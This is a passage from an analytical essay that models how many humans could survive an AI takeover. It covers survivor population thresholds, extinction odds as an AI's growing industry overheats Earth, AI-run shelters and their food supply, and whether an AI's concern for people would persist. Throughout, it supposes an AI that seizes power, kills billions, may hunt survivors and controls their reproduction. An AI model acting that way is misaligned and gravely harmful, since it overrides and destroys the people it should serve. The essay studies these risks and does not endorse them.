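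Marin and Beluffi (*Computing the minimal crew*, 2018) used the program to simulate a 6,300-year voyage with a plague in year 2500. A starting crew of 98 was enough for every simulated voyage to succeed under strict rules. Each year the program counted the crew, stopped new pregnancies if the ship was more than 90 percent full, and prevented close relatives from having children together. When the rules instead fixed an average of two children per woman, regardless of conditions on board, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 lasted only about 1,300 years.

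The low figure therefore fits a group whose births someone manages, such as people living in an AI's reserve. Survivors the AI overlooked would have no one managing their births and would also face droughts, epidemics and wars, so thousands is a safer minimum for them. A smaller group wouldn't necessarily die out. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of some inherited diseases as a result.

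Rodriguez estimates that, even without damage to the climate, the chance of extinction passes 50 percent once the number of survivors worldwide falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. This threshold is higher than the genetic minimum because bad luck can destroy a small population before inbreeding does.

### A million survivors on a changing planet

Suppose a million people are left, in 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the climate stays as it is. Rodriguez's method is to estimate the chance that every group dies out. If each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Being scattered protects the species because a drought in one valley doesn't affect a village on another continent.

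Some disasters would reach every group. If q is each group's own chance of dying out, n is the number of groups, and c is the chance of a disaster that kills them all, then:

Chance of extinction = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With a thousand groups, the second term is almost zero, so the answer is very close to c. Industrial growth on Earth would push c towards 100 percent, because heat and lost sunlight would affect every group.

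In the table below, 90 percent of the groups fail within ten years and the rest then grow by 1 percent a year, unless the planet becomes too hot. In the last two columns, the AI starts with as much industry as exists today and doubles it every year on Earth, which makes most of the planet lethally hot after about 11 years.

| Years after the takeover | 1 million survivors, stable climate | 10 million survivors, stable climate | 1 million survivors, growing industry | 10 million survivors, growing industry |
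|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million | Fewer than 100,000 | Fewer than 1 million |
| 15 | 105,000 | 1.05 million | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 240,000 | 2.4 million | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.8 million | 18 million | 0 | 0 |

If industry keeps growing, a group of survivors ten times larger would not last even a year longer, although in a stable climate it would have ten times as many descendants. Moving somewhere cooler would help only briefly. A refuge where people could bear twice as much waste heat would last about one year longer than the rest of the planet, because industry would double again in that year. Only a limit on the AI's growth on Earth, or a move into space, would give these survivors decades.

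Research on disasters assumes that the planet recovers, so it doesn't cover a Dyson swarm that keeps blocking sunlight. Rodriguez expects the cooling after a nuclear war to last ten years at most, and Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) also plan for ten years in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled*. In those cases, survivors could eat stored grain and fish until the sunlight came back. People may also cope differently if there is no recovery. Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) argue that existing theories of how people cope with disaster assume stable institutions and an eventual return to normal.

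The studies also assume that nobody is hunting the survivors. Rodriguez expects scattered bands to find one another by lighting fires on high ground or repairing radios, and to form groups large enough to last. An AI that still treated people as a threat could notice the same signals. Bands that hid from it might also stay hidden from each other and remain too small to last.

### People the AI keeps

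People the AI kept alive could outlive their original habitat because the AI's industry would replace it. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that the AI could improve the shelters as it gained resources, and give people a whole star after a few decades.

The shelters would need air, water, cooling and food that doesn't come from fields. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, studied how the United States could feed itself if every crop died but its factories still worked. The best option was edible bacteria that grow on natural gas. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16 percent of its annual gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of factories to grow the bacteria. At the same cost per person, factories for 8.2 billion people would cost about $13 trillion, a little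 over a tenth of the world's annual output.

Present-day bacterial food lacks some nutrients, so people would also need supplements or other foods. Growing crops under lamps would take far more energy than making bacterial food. Feeding the United States this way would take at least seven times the electricity the country now generates, and feeding the whole world would take about four times as much power as people now use for everything. Waste heat would become lethal once industry grew to roughly a thousand times its present size, and feeding the world with these crops would take only about half a percent of that industry's power.

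Timing could be a bigger problem than energy. Richards estimates that American food stocks would last 21 or 22 months under rationing, even in September, just before the main harvests. Cole estimates that the world has four months of food, which would leave much less time. If the AI ruined farmland before its food plants were running, billions of people could starve even though the AI meant to save them.

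The number of people an AI kept alive would depend on why it wanted them. An AI that cared about the wishes of living people would try to save everyone. An AI that only wanted the human species to exist could keep a few hundred people and manage their births, and more than 99.9999 percent of humanity would die. A reader suggested that an AI might not need to keep even those few hundred, because it might accept an imitation of humanity, as some people accept a plush toy in place of a pet.

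Yudkowsky and Soares expect even less. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, says the most plausible way for humanity to survive is as digital copies sold to aliens.

Survivors' freedom could also vary widely. Raemon thought many sympathetic outsiders would trade for "a pretty nice zoo" that also served some other aim, rather than for exactly what people want. A very small reserve might have to restrict reproduction, as in Marin and Beluffi's simulation, where crew members couldn't freely decide when to have children or with whom. A settlement of millions could leave such choices to its inhabitants. Even a generous AI would probably forbid survivors to build another superintelligence.

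### How long the keeper's motive would last

People in a shelter couldn't make the AI keep looking after them. If the chance that it stops is h each year, the chance that they last t years is (1 − h)ᵗ. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 300 years, h can be no higher than about 1 in 2,800. For a million years, the limit is about 1 in 10 million.

Those odds aren't hopeless, because an AI has a strong reason to protect its aims. If it wants people to live, it can foresee that a future version without that wish might let them die. But a small concern might not be among the aims it protects. One commenter on Greenblatt's *Notes* thought the pressure to settle on stable goals might favour a single motive over several that share power. The commenter put the chance that an AI ends up just maximising its top goal at about 50 percent. If that goal were something other than people, their shelter could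 close even though the AI's values had become more stable.

Much of this danger may come early, because an AI is likely to redesign itself most often while it is growing quickly. If each redesign had a 1 percent chance of removing its concern for people, that concern would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred redesigns. Once the redesigns stopped, the yearly risk could fall almost to zero.

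The AI could also neglect people even if its goals did not change. Greenblatt worries that it would never get round to rescuing people if doing so were a tiny priority, and the same worry applies to later repairs. A failure of the air supply could kill everyone in a sealed shelter within hours or days, and a failure of food production would kill them within months. People on a habitable Earth might hardly notice if the AI forgot them for a century. Sparing the planet would therefore protect people against neglect, which shelters could not do, though it would delay the AI longer at the start.

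Stockpiles, spare parts and many separate shelters would help survivors last longer, as would letting people run the machinery themselves. But if the AI shut all the shelters, the number of them would make no difference.

### Whether partial survival is stable

Levin expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, and sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and lets the rest live. The survivors would have to inconvenience the AI so little that it tolerated them permanently.

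The argument is strong for people the AI has merely overlooked, because nothing protects them once its industry reaches their land.

Levin thinks partial survival would require the AI to have an oddly precise level of concern for people. This argument is weaker for people the AI chooses to keep alive, because a wide range of levels would lead to that outcome. For example, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people might kill half of humanity to win, then shelter the other half once it was secure. Its level of concern would stay the same throughout, while 4 billion people would die and the rest would survive long term.

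Rounding people up could also leave a middle group. An AI in a hurry might shelter people in large cities, whom it could collect quickly, and leave remote farmers behind. Those farmers, the people best able to survive without industry, would then die when their habitat failed.

Levin's view that survivors are either safe or doomed may be close to right over thousands of years, because a group without reliable protection would eventually die out. But people alive at the takeover need protection only for their own lifetimes. If an AI had an even chance of abandoning its shelters within 300 years, with the same risk every year, someone with 55 years left to live would have an 88 percent chance of living out those years under its protection, and most of the danger would fall on their descendants.
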